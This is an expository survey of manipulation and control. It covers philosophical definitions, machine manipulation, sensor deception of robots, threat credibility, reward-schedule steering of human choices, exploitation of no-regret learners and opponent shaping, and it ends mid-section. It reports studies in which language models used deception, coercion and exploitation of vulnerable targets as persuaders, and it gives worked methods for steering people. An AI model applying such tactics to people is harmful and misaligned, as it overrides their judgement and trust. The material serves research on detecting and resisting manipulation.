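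Gorin proposes a fourth account, in which manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. One test is whether the controller would have done the same thing if the reasons had been different. Carlos would have praised Lucinda's work even if he had thought it incompetent, but a health department would presumably withdraw the photograph if smoking turned out to be harmless. If the mother would say the same things to her son on the eve of his final exams, she is not tracking his reasons for visiting. It is hard to specify which reasons matter. The son may have a moral reason to visit and a practical reason to stay at home and study, and an influence can track one without tracking the other.

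We can infer from these definitions how each account would classify the three cases:

| Account | Mother's true statements | Photograph of a lung | Carlos's sincere praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if her aim is obvious | No | Yes, because he hides his motive |
| Non-rational influence | Yes, if they work through guilt | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | Only if the guilt is excessive | No, because the fear is appropriate | Yes, about his motive |
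| Pressure | Yes, if guilt counts as a cost of refusing | Probably not | No |
| Failure to track reasons | Only if she would say them regardless | No | Yes |

The last account gives the most plausible answers overall, and it doesn't count every appeal to emotion as manipulation. But it leaves unclear whether a teenager who nags for a phone that would in fact be useful is being manipulative.

Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure induces people to act against their own better judgement. A parent who thinks the phone is a bad idea but gives in anyway may be making such a mistake. But the parent might also sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth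 buying a phone for, in which case the teenager has still nagged but the parent has made no mistake.

Cohen thinks no definition of manipulation will cover every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness or hiding what one is doing, and thinks we call influence manipulative when it resembles operating a person like a machine. This recalls Levin's axis, since the manipulator uses on a person the kind of tool that suits a simpler system. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to put one another at ease. As a practical alternative for ethics, Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the particular feature of an influence that troubles us and asking whether that feature is a problem. Her approach also suits the study of control, because an experimenter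 can check whether a message was false, hid its purpose or threatened a penalty without first defining manipulation.

### Whether a machine can manipulate

*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) points out that Noggle's account defines manipulative acts as intentional. Suppose an advertising program tries thousands of messages, keeps the ones that sell most, and ends up telling lonely people that all their friends already own the product. Nobody chose that message to exploit loneliness, and the program may have no representation of loneliness. If manipulation requires an intention, it is hard to find a manipulator here.

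One response is to make the requirement of intention easier to satisfy. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) cites a definition under which an algorithm intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. By that standard, the advertising program probably has no intention, since it just keeps what sells. A language model might have one if it notes that a customer is anxious and then writes an offer that expires in ten minutes.

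Another response is to look for negligence. Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator disregards whether its method reveals reasons to the target. On this view, the company that runs the advertising program could be the manipulator, because it doesn't care how the messages work as long as they sell. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts with the target instead, and counts their behaviour as manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. On this account, technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. This avoids the puzzle about machine minds, but we need to agree on what is unjust.

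In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Pepp, Sterken and colleagues compare three positions: adjusting existing theories of manipulation slightly, deciding that it doesn't matter whether machines literally manipulate as long as describing them that way helps us make sense of them, or changing our concept of manipulation to fit machines better. They tentatively prefer the third.

Dennett's definition of control raises the same question, since his controller has desires about the target's states. An experimenter can partly answer this question without looking inside the system, by giving it a new goal and keeping the target the same. If the system's messages change in ways that would achieve the new goal, then they depend on their likely effects on the target. That dependence is reason enough to defend against the system, whether or not we call it an intention.

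### Byrnes on guidance and free will

The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes wants to design AI systems that give people good advice without manipulating them, so he needs a distinction between the two that is precise enough to build into a machine. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that the ordinary distinction rests on incoherent intuitions about free will.

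Every choice has earlier causes, including biology, circumstances and other people's advice. Yet we tend to think of a choice as starting with the person's will, so it seems less free when we learn of an earlier cause, such as a hunger hormone. We think of manipulation in the same way. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does, and that person presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will and treat the other person as his instrument. But if a friend warns you that an investment is a fraud and you take your money out, that decision also traces back to your friend. So we can't separate guidance from manipulation by asking whether a choice began with the chooser's will.

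Byrnes adds that the words "influence" and "manipulation" partly express approval and disapproval. People buy books about how to influence others, but would be embarrassed to buy the same advice if the title called it manipulation. An AI system that wanted a particular outcome might steer people towards it while classifying everything it did as helpful advice. The better it could predict people, the less it would need the idea that their choices originate with them.

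Byrnes considers several ways to replace the ordinary distinction. One, which Max Harms proposed as a stopgap, is to compare what people want after talking to an AI system with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. Byrnes objects that true information can also change what someone wants. Harms replies that the comparison should apply only to values. Learning that a shop is closed changes your plan to go there but not your values, whereas harrowing stories about pigs may change how much you care about pigs. Byrnes accepts that he may have overstated his objection. Another proposal is that the system shouldn't care what people end up believing or wanting, but Byrnes doubts that anyone can explain a difficult new idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. He guesses that manipulation has no exact definition that would help in designing safe AI.

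One commenter on Byrnes's post defines deception without mentioning free will. Under this definition, A deceives B by telling B falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give B false beliefs, which B then acts on in a way that serves A's preferences. This covers the button case, but not cases where a controller changes what someone wants.

A better reply, from another commenter, is that guidance leaves the outcome dependent on the person receiving it. Suppose an AI system wants everyone to choose a future full of pink ponies, and tailors its arguments to each listener. We can predict that all the listeners will choose ponies without knowing anything about them as people. To predict what they would choose after good advice, we have to know what they are like. In information theory terms, manipulated choices carry information about the controller's goal, while advised choices carry information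 about the targets' values. This distinction holds however far back the causes of either kind of choice go.

This test needs care because a good adviser will get everyone out of a burning building, whatever those people value. In that case, we can change the adviser's goal instead. An honest adviser who wanted people to stay would still tell them to leave, but a manipulator would not.

But the test also assumes that we know which of a person's values to use, so Byrnes's argument still has some force. If we use the values people have afterwards, successful brainwashing counts as guidance, because its victims are glad of it. If we use only their earlier values, nobody can guide them to better ones. A third commenter suggests asking which ways of changing one's mind a person regards as legitimate. For example, many people refuse heroin even though they expect that they would enjoy it and want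 more. Byrnes thinks "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not manipulative", but that it doesn't give an exact definition either. The distinction between guidance and manipulation is therefore clearer when a controller tries to change someone's beliefs or plans than when it tries to change their values.

### Deception as control of what the target senses

Roboticists have a model of deception that avoids most of these disputes. Steven LaValle and colleagues, who study virtual reality for robots as well as people, describe one agent, the producer, that creates an illusion and another, the receiver, that experiences it. The producer changes the surroundings to change what the receiver perceives.

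Suppose the receiver is a robot in a corridor with a wall four metres ahead, and the producer wants it to turn as though the wall were one metre away. Let x be the state of the world and h the robot's sensor, so that the robot receives the reading

$y = h(x)$

Different states can give the same reading, and the illusion depends on this. Let $x'_t$ be the state at time t of the world that the producer wants the robot to believe in, and let $\tilde{x}_t$ be the state of the real world with the producer's equipment in it. The illusion is perfect if

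$h(\tilde{x}_t) = h(x'_t) \quad \text{at every time } t$

The robot then receives exactly the readings that the imaginary wall would have produced. A more intelligent robot would have no more evidence, because the readings are its only access to the world.

If the sensor measures distance by timing a pulse of light, an echo from four metres away takes about 27 nanoseconds and one from a metre away takes about 7. To simulate a wall one metre away, the producer has to send a false echo that arrives after about 7 nanoseconds. If the robot then rolls forward 20 centimetres, the imaginary wall should be 80 centimetres away, so the next echo has to arrive after about 5.3 nanoseconds. The producer therefore has to know how the sensor works, what it would measure in the imaginary world, and where the robot is at each moment.

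To get a particular action, the producer also has to know how the robot responds to its readings. Knowing this can make the job easier. If the robot turns whenever a reading falls below 1.5 metres, the producer may need only one crude false echo rather than a convincing simulated wall. But an illusion can only trigger actions that the robot would take in response to some possible reading, so the producer can't make it reverse if its program never does.

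The producer is also limited by sensors it doesn't control. If the robot has a bumper and drives forward a metre without touching anything, the illusion of an obstacle fails. The producer could put a board there for it to hit, but then the obstacle would be real. In the scheduling example, A falsely tells B that B's employer has agreed to Monday. B can check by asking the employer, so A has to intercept that message too or rely on B not sending it.

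Knowing that deception is common doesn't always protect the target. Suppose turning delays the robot by one minute and hitting a real wall delays it by 100. It should turn whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the wall is real, so a producer can keep exploiting it even if most of the robot's wall readings are false. The judge in the last section needed to be at least 50% sure of guilt, so she ignored a prosecutor who could lie. The robot needs far less certainty because ignoring a true warning would delay it much longer than turning.

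People also deceive others by arranging what they see. In an example that Gorin takes from Carol Rovane, a prankster knows that you take your umbrella whenever your housemates take theirs. The prankster removes every umbrella but yours from the stand, and you infer that the others expect rain. The prankster says nothing, but has to know your rule, and the trick fails if you meet a housemate on the stairs. A true statement can also deceive. In another of Gorin's cases, David and Jack are both attracted to Susan, who is Catholic, and Jack prefers to date Catholics. David mentions that he saw her going into a synagogue, though he knows she was there to plan a charity event, and Jack wrongly infers that she isn't Catholic.

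### What makes a threat work

A threat leaves the target's picture of the world accurate, if the controller means it, and changes what the target will gain or lose. Suppose B prefers Thursday, and A threatens to drop the project unless B accepts Monday. The payoffs might be as follows, with higher numbers better:

| Outcome | B's payoff | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B accepts Monday | 4 | 6 |
| B insists on Thursday and A goes along with it | 6 | 4 |
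| B insists on Thursday and A drops the project | 0 | 1 |

Without the threat, B chooses Thursday and gets 6. If B is certain that A will carry out the threat, the choice is between 4 for Monday and 0 for Thursday, so B accepts Monday.

B first has to understand the threat. If A writes only that it "may have to rethink the project", B may read this as information rather than a threat and book Thursday. A has to convey what it wants, what the penalty is, and that the penalty depends on B's choice.

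The threat also has to be credible, and this one has a weakness. Once B has insisted on Thursday, A gets 4 by going along with it and only 1 by dropping the project. If B knows this, B will expect A to back down. Let q be the probability, in B's view, that A would carry out the threat. Accepting Monday is better for B if

$4 > 6(1-q) + 0 \times q$

which means that q must be greater than one third. More generally, if complying costs the target c and the penalty would cost it d, a threat works when

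$q \times d > c$

A small but certain penalty can therefore work where an enormous one that nobody believes in fails. Here c is 2 and d is 6. Even a certain penalty would fail if B would lose more than 6 by accepting Monday.

The formula assumes that compliance keeps the target safe. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will drop the project after a refusal, insisting on Thursday is worth 3 on average. Accepting Monday is worth more than that only if the chance that A drops the project even after B accepts is below 25%. Similarly, a target has less reason to pay a blackmailer who is likely to come back for more money.

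A can make its threat more credible by giving up the option to back down. Its employer might program it to cancel the project automatically unless B accepts Monday, and let B inspect the program. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment central to his work on bargaining. A reputation for carrying out threats can also make them more credible. A loses 3 points by carrying out the threat, but if this makes later threats work, A gains 2 points each time it gets its preferred day, so two such meetings more than make up for the loss. A can also bluff, but this relies on deception, because B has to believe something false about what A will do.

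Offers change payoffs as well. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues group conditional costs and offers together, and note that people don't usually object to paying workers a salary. When an offer succeeds, the controller has to pay. In the example, A gains 2 from Monday and B loses 2, so A would have to hand over its entire gain to compensate B. If B gives in to a threat, A doesn't have to carry it out and gives up nothing, which is part of why threats appeal to controllers who don't mind the harm.

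Much of what people call manipulation by pressure has the same structure. Irving's sulking is a penalty that Tonya can avoid by doing what he wants. The doctor's displeasure works the same way. The penalties are small, but so is the burden of complying. Calling such cases manipulation or weak coercion doesn't change how the two compare.

### Language models with a persuasive goal

Language models can use all of these means in conversation. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight models do so. They gave the models 472 tasks with harmful aims, such as running a financial scam or spreading misinformation. They also included 100 ethically neutral tasks to see whether the models would use unethical methods for harmless purposes. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the tasks, and human annotators removed the implausible ones.

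In each conversation, the model being tested played the persuader, and a second model, normally GPT-4o, played the target. Only the persuader knew its goal and the true facts, such as the real quality of a product it was selling. The persuader could repeat its request after each rejection, and the conversation ended when the target accepted or after 15 turns. Annotators checked whether the persuader had refused the task outright. If it hadn't, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the conversation for 15 unethical tactics in four groups: emotional manipulation, coercive control, deception and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A score of 0 meant that a tactic was absent, 1 that the evidence was unclear and 2 that the persuader had clearly used it. People who checked these scores found 92.6% of them accurate.

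Most of the models did not consistently refuse harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the majority, while Mistral-7B accepted most of them. Closed-source models generally refused more often, although the openly available Qwen2.5-7B refused more often than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most but used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. Its use of these tactics is hard to compare with that of other models, because the models accepted different tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded its own conversations.

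Liu and colleagues then gave four of the models targets with different personalities: emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious or resilient. When the persuaders could see these descriptions, they adapted their tactics to the target's weaknesses and used those tactics more intensively, even for neutral goals. This adaptation is part of what we would expect from a system that plans its influence. Persuaders also used more unethical tactics when they stood to benefit from success or were under pressure, for example from a deadline. The stronger models were generally better at achieving harmful goals.

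Since a language model played every target, the experiment can't show how often these tactics would work on people. It is better evidence of what the persuaders would write. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores may not apply to newer systems. Liu and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can run the same tasks on current models.

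## Steering a target that learns from experience

Lies and threats work on the habits a target already has. If the target learns from experience, a controller can also give it new habits by choosing its experiences. Suppose B books a meeting with A every week and keeps a record of how well each day has worked. A wants to meet on Mondays, so it confirms Monday requests at once and takes hours to answer any others. B will learn to ask for Mondays without A having to mention them.

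To do this well, A needs to know B's learning rule, the procedure by which an experience changes what B does next. One simple rule keeps an estimate Q of how good each option is. After each result r, it moves the estimate for the chosen option part of the way towards that result:

$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha (r - Q)$

Suppose α is 0.2, a quick reply counts as 1 and a slow one as 0, and B's estimates for Monday and Thursday both start at 0.5. One quick reply on a Monday raises Monday's estimate to 0.6, and five in a row raise it to about 0.84. One slow reply on a Thursday lowers Thursday's estimate to 0.4. B updates only the estimate for the day it has just tried, so once it has settled on Mondays, it won't notice if A starts answering Thursday requests quickly too.

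A repeats four steps:

1. Predict how each experience it could provide would change B's behaviour.
2. Provide the one that does most for the wanted behaviour, allowing for later rounds.
3. Observe what B does.
4. Update the prediction and start again.

This takes more than plasticity in B, since a target that reacts by reflex has no habits for experience to change.

### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

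Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated this loop for human targets. Training a program directly on people would have taken too many practice rounds, so they worked in three stages. First, they recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network, the "learner model", to predict each person's next choice from that person's history. Second, they froze the learner model and trained another program, the adversary, against it. The adversary chose what the model experienced and was rewarded whenever the model behaved as the researchers wanted. Third, they used the adversary to run the task for new participants.

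In the first task, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice they saw a smiley or a sad face, and each smiley earned them a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one of the squares, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it couldn't just reward the target. Before each choice, it also had to fix which squares, if any, would give a reward.

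The learner model was built from data on 484 people, and the adversary was then tested on 157 others. These 157 people chose the target square 70% of the time, whereas one might expect 50% when both squares carry equal rewards. In simulations, the learner model chose it 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of people may explain the gap.

The adversary exploited the fact that people saw only the result for the square they chose. In simulations, it began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the simulated person was choosing that square regularly, it used up the other square's rewards on trials when the person chose the target and so couldn't see them. It then rewarded the target square only occasionally, and more often if the person started choosing the other one. Some simulated people tended to return to the target square after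 an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary put a reward on the other square for the trial right after that try. Every result that a participant saw was accurate, but the rewards they saw were a misleading sample of those on offer.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learners, programs that learn by a rule like B's. They then tried each adversary on the other's target. The percentages show how often the target square was the choice:

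| Adversary trained against | Used on Q-learners | Used on the model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| The model of people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Both adversaries in a column faced the same kind of target, so the differences within it come from the controller's skill. If 76.4% is the best possible rate with the model of people, the adversary built for Q-learners had a skill of only about 0.3 there (8.1 of a possible 26.4 points). It had learned to steer Q-learners well, but they follow a different learning rule.

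The second task had 350 trials. In 90% of them, a common shape appeared and people had to press the space bar. In the rest, a rare shape appeared and they had to hold back. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were, and it received no information about people's responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more prone to errors, but still spread them out. Bunching them together would probably have made people more alert.

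In the third task, participants received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the adversary, playing the trustee, chose what share to return. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid a lot at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The method also works for benign goals. A second version, designed to leave both players with equal earnings, produced a smaller earnings gap than either the earnings-maximizing version or the random trustee.

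The adversary relies on the predictions of a learner model trained on data from people under ordinary conditions. An effective adversary may push people into situations those data don't cover, where the predictions could be poor. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce this problem. It would probably get worse if the adversary could vary much more than two rewards.

### Choice engineering

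Dan and Loewenstein introduced the two-square task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Choice architecture, a term coined by the economist Richard Thaler, means using qualitative psychological principles to influence choices. Dan and Loewenstein defined choice engineering as doing this with quantitative models. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to spread 25 rewards for each option over 100 trials, and an engineer can use a good model to search for the most effective one.

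The first test used a simulated Q-learner. A choice architect might rely on first impressions and put all the target option's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end, which led the learner to choose the target 55% of the time. The best fixed schedule for a Q-learner raised this to 64%, and a schedule that adapted to the learner's choices raised it to 70%. But when the engineer optimised for the wrong model of choice, one called CATIE, the fixed schedule achieved 53% and the adaptive one 52%, both below the architect's 55%.

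Dan and Loewenstein then announced a competition for schedules that would work on people, with separate tracks for fixed and adaptive entries. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. The best results came from an adaptive algorithm that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They based it on the qualitative hypothesis that people find regular patterns attractive even when the patterns bring no extra money. The algorithm at first rewarded every second choice of the target option, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. It hid the other option's rewards in trials where the target would also pay, or left them until the end.

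Participants chose the target option 69.8% of the time, about five percentage points more than with the best fixed schedule. Dezfouli and colleagues achieved almost the same rate, 70%, using a neural network on a very similar task with different participants. A good qualitative guess about the learning rule can apparently do as well as a fitted model, at least when the controller can respond to what the target does.

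Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports instead that a schedule based on CATIE was the most effective in the competition and significantly outperformed those based on intuition. This probably refers only to the track for fixed schedules, because Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared their algorithm with every entry in both tracks. If so, the quantitative model won the fixed track, and the qualitative principle won the track in which schedules could adjust to the participant.

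The results don't show that such methods would work as well outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations. They cite a meta-analysis that estimated the average effect of nudges, small changes in how options appear, at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. But they controlled every reward that participants received for 100 consecutive choices, and few people trying to influence shoppers or voters have nearly that much control. Apps that decide what each user sees next may come closer.

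People also differ in how far rewards can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to behaviour under ordinary and adversarial rewards, and examined where a person's preference would settle if an option kept going unrewarded. In the two-option task, this point moved from −0.24 to 1.11 on a log-odds scale where zero means indifference, so the adversary had reversed the underlying preference as well as swaying individual choices. Behaviour before the manipulation predicted who would be susceptible (a correlation of −0.60), and 36% of people resisted. George and colleagues propose checking users' records for the same kind of shift to detect companies that covertly steer people through rewards.

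### Exploiting learners that have no regrets

Game theorists have studied how much a controller can gain from a target whose learning rule meets some standard of good performance. The usual standard is regret. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be A's and B's actions in round t, and u be B's payoff. B's regret after T rounds is how much better it would have done with the best single action, repeated throughout, against the same actions by A:

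$\text{Regret} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t)$

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever A does.

The benchmark for A is the Stackelberg value, the most A can get per round if it openly commits to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and B responds in B's own best interest. The prosecutor who had to choose his investigation in advance was in a similar position. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) showed that A can get more than the Stackelberg value against some no-regret learners, which have to discover A's strategy for themselves.

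The following game shows how. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B plays left | B plays middle | B plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays up | 0, 1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| A plays down | 0, −5 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A wants the bottom right cell, but can't get it reliably by commitment. If A commits to playing down, B plays middle and A gets −2. B will play right only if A plays up at least half the time, and then A's average payoff from right is at most 0. A's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

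Now suppose B doesn't know A's strategy and simply plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. It starts with left, and moves to right if right draws level. (This rule isn't quite no-regret, but standard no-regret rules that add a little randomness to it behave in nearly the same way in a long game.) A plays up for 50 rounds and then down for 50:

| Rounds | A plays | B plays | A's running total | B's running total |
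|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 51–60 | Down | Left | 0 | 0 |
| 61–100 | Down | Right | 80 | 0 |

Middle would have been B's best response in the last 40 rounds, but it lost a point in each of the first 50, and its record only catches up as the game ends. A averages 0.8 per round instead of 0 because it spent the first half giving B a misleading history.

B has no regret at all. Its total is 0, and it would also have scored 0 by always playing middle or always playing right (always playing left would have scored −200). What B should regret is playing right in the particular rounds when it did. A stricter standard, swap regret, picks this up. It compares B's total with what B would have earned by replacing each of its actions with another, consistently, wherever it occurred:

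$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, \pi(b_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t)$

Here π is a rule such as "play middle whenever you played right". That rule would have earned B 40 more points, so B's swap regret is 40. A learner that keeps swap regret low would notice that right was doing worse than middle and switch to middle, and A would lose 2 points in every round after that.

Deng and colleagues proved that against a no-swap-regret learner, A can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. They also proved that the ordinary no-regret standard guarantees the same limit when the learner has only two actions, which is why the example needed three. With only left and right, replacing every left with right means always playing right, which ordinary regret already covers.

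Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any run of play in which a learner has swap regret R, there is a game in which a controller would earn R/2 from that learner, even though the controller's Stackelberg value is at most zero. Even with low swap regret, the controller's advantage can take a very long time to disappear, and learners need stronger guarantees in games with private information or several moves in sequence, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).

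The controller may not know the game well enough to work out its best commitment, and finding it from a learner's responses can take many rounds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner relies on its totals so far, like B, but much more slowly if the learner keeps its swap regret low, which also makes it harder to exploit. The controller can always secure at least its Stackelberg value against one no-regret learner, but *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two such learners in which it gets less.

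These guarantees limit what a controller can gain at the learner's expense, but they don't necessarily prevent control. In the choice-engineering task, always picking the same option would have earned exactly 25 rewards, whichever option it was. The participants whom Shani-Narkiss and colleagues steered earned about 25 on average, so they had almost no regret in the ordinary sense, yet they chose the target option twice as often as the other. When both options yield the same rewards, learning to protect one's earnings does little to prevent steering.

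### Opponent shaping

The controller may also be learning. An ordinary, or "naive", learner treats other agents as fixed and adjusts its own strategy to raise its payoff. In opponent shaping, an agent also accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The idea goes back to *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017), which introduced a method usually called LOLA.

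Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the adjustable numbers that determine A's and B's strategies, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ be their payoffs. A naive A tries to improve $V_A(\theta_A, \theta_B)$. A LOLA agent tries to improve $V_A(\theta_A, \theta_B + \Delta\theta_B)$, where $\Delta\theta_B$ is the next step it expects B to take in learning. That step depends on how A plays, so A can adjust its play to change the step. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) gives the update in essentially this form:

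$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_A} V_A + \delta\eta\,[\nabla_{\theta_B} V_A]^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\theta_A}\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B$

Here ∇ is a slope, or how fast a payoff changes as a strategy changes, and δ and η are the sizes of A's and B's learning steps. The first added term is the update a naive learner would make. The second multiplies how much A would gain from a change in B's strategy by how much A's strategy affects the direction in which B learns. If either factor is zero, A gains nothing by trying to shape B's learning.

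The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. *LOQA* (2024) uses these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. In a single round, both do better by defecting. In the iterated version they play many rounds, and each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose B cooperates with probability c in every round. A cooperates with probability r if B cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Their average payoffs in a long game are

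$V_A = -2 + 2c - rc, \qquad V_B = -2 + 2rc - c$

The slope of B's payoff in c is 2r − 1, so B learns to cooperate more if r is above one half and less if r is below it. The slope of A's payoff in r is −c, because returning B's cooperation reduces A's payoff. If A is naive, it therefore lowers r, B learns to defect, and both end up with a payoff of −2.

In this game, LOLA adds the term η × (2 − r) × 2 to A's slope. If η is 0.5, the term equals 2 − r, which is never less than c, so A keeps raising r until it reaches 1. B learns to cooperate once r passes one half. At r = 1, A copies B's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat, and both get −1. A has given up some payoff in each round to change what B learns from experience.

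In the original experiments, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in most runs, whereas pairs of naive learners defected. Foerster and colleagues also matched LOLA against other learning algorithms. It scored highest in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and near the middle in repeated matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

The exact form of LOLA needs access to the other agent's parameters, which a controller working through a channel wouldn't have. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that Foerster and colleagues also estimated these parameters by modelling the opponent. LOLA is also limited because it looks only one learning step ahead and assumes that the opponent is naive.

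Work with language models has dropped some of these requirements. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which describes itself as the first study of its kind, had language-model agents play together while they learned, and then turned one of them into a shaper. Its method, ShapeLLM, gives the shaper information through structured natural-language prompts. The shaper then influences what the other agent learns just by interacting with it, without the method calculating that agent's learning step. The study therefore comes much closer than LOLA to control through a channel.

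### When both agents shape each other

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to the other's shaping. Earlier researchers suspected that these mistaken assumptions were also why LOLA agents can move away from outcomes where ordinary learners would settle. COLA's method tries to make each agent's assumptions match how the other really learns, but the paper also proves that even this doesn't always keep agents at those outcomes.

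Shaping can also lead to unfair outcomes. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, A does even better against a naive B by setting r at 0.6 instead of 1, a strategy game theorists call extortion. B still learns to cooperate every time, because it loses 1 by cooperating but gets back 1.2 on average. A then gets −0.6 per round and B gets −1.8, which is barely better for B than mutual defection.

Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that mutual vulnerability to extortion can lead agents to cooperate. They trained sequence models, a class of neural networks that includes language models, against a wide variety of other players. The agents learned to work out how the other player was behaving and respond well to it through in-context learning, which means they adapted during a game without any change to their parameters. This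 made them open to extortion, because another player could shape how they adapted. When two agents put this pressure on each other, they learned to cooperate. Unlike some earlier methods, this did not require telling the agents how the other learned or making one learn more slowly than the other.

The simplified game suggests why extortion might give way to cooperation. Suppose both players cooperate in the first round, and after that each returns the other's cooperation 60% of the time. Cooperation soon dies out, and five rounds later each cooperates only about 8% of the time. Over the whole game, each gains 2.5 points more than if both had always defected. If A returns cooperation 80% of the time, cooperation lasts longer, and A's gain rises to about 2.7 while B's rises to about 3.8. So A benefits from being less greedy, and B has the same incentive. But this holds only if the other player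 returns cooperation more than half the time. Below that, each does better by cooperating less, and both end up defecting.

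## What makes a controller skilful

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned how people choose before it interacted with the people it had to steer. In conversation, a controller usually has to learn about the target as it goes. Four parts of conversational skill are modelling the target's beliefs and aims, choosing the message, adapting to replies, and planning over several turns. Suppose A is again trying to get B to accept Monday. A could find out what B's employer cares about, pick the fact most likely to matter, answer B's objections, and decide what to ask before making its case. To learn how much one part of the skill matters, an experimenter has to improve it and leave the others unchanged.

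### Modelling the target and planning ahead

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced MindGames, a game that comes close to doing this for the first part. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target starts out preferring one of the two proposals that the persuader doesn't want, and it would switch to the other if it learned everything. It will choose the persuader's favourite if it learns two particular facts without the rest. The persuader therefore has to be selective, like the prosecutor, and the right facts to reveal depend on what the target knows and values.

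In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) first tested persuaders on a program that answers questions truthfully, never volunteers information, and changes its choice only when the facts it has learned favour the change. Flattery and confident wording therefore have no effect on it. In one condition, persuaders could see the program's information and preferences. In the other, they had to find these out by asking. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled in the first condition but did no better than chance in the second, so its success with this target depended on being given an accurate picture of it. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

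Moore and colleagues think o3 failed because it struggled to plan several steps ahead. That may be right, but a persuader who can't see the target's values also has to ask good questions and interpret the answers, and o3 could have failed at that instead. To test planning alone, researchers could give two persuaders the same information about the target and let only one of them plan. The result also covers only one model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

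When people replaced the program as targets, o3 no longer needed the planning ability it lacked. It outperformed human persuaders both in a second experiment, where the targets played a role with assigned values, and in a third, where they acted on their own values. The difference was significant when o3 could see the target's state of mind. People respond to rhetoric and tend to be cooperative, which gave o3 ways to succeed that were unavailable with the program. So planning may be essential for controlling some targets but of little use with others.

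### Choosing the message

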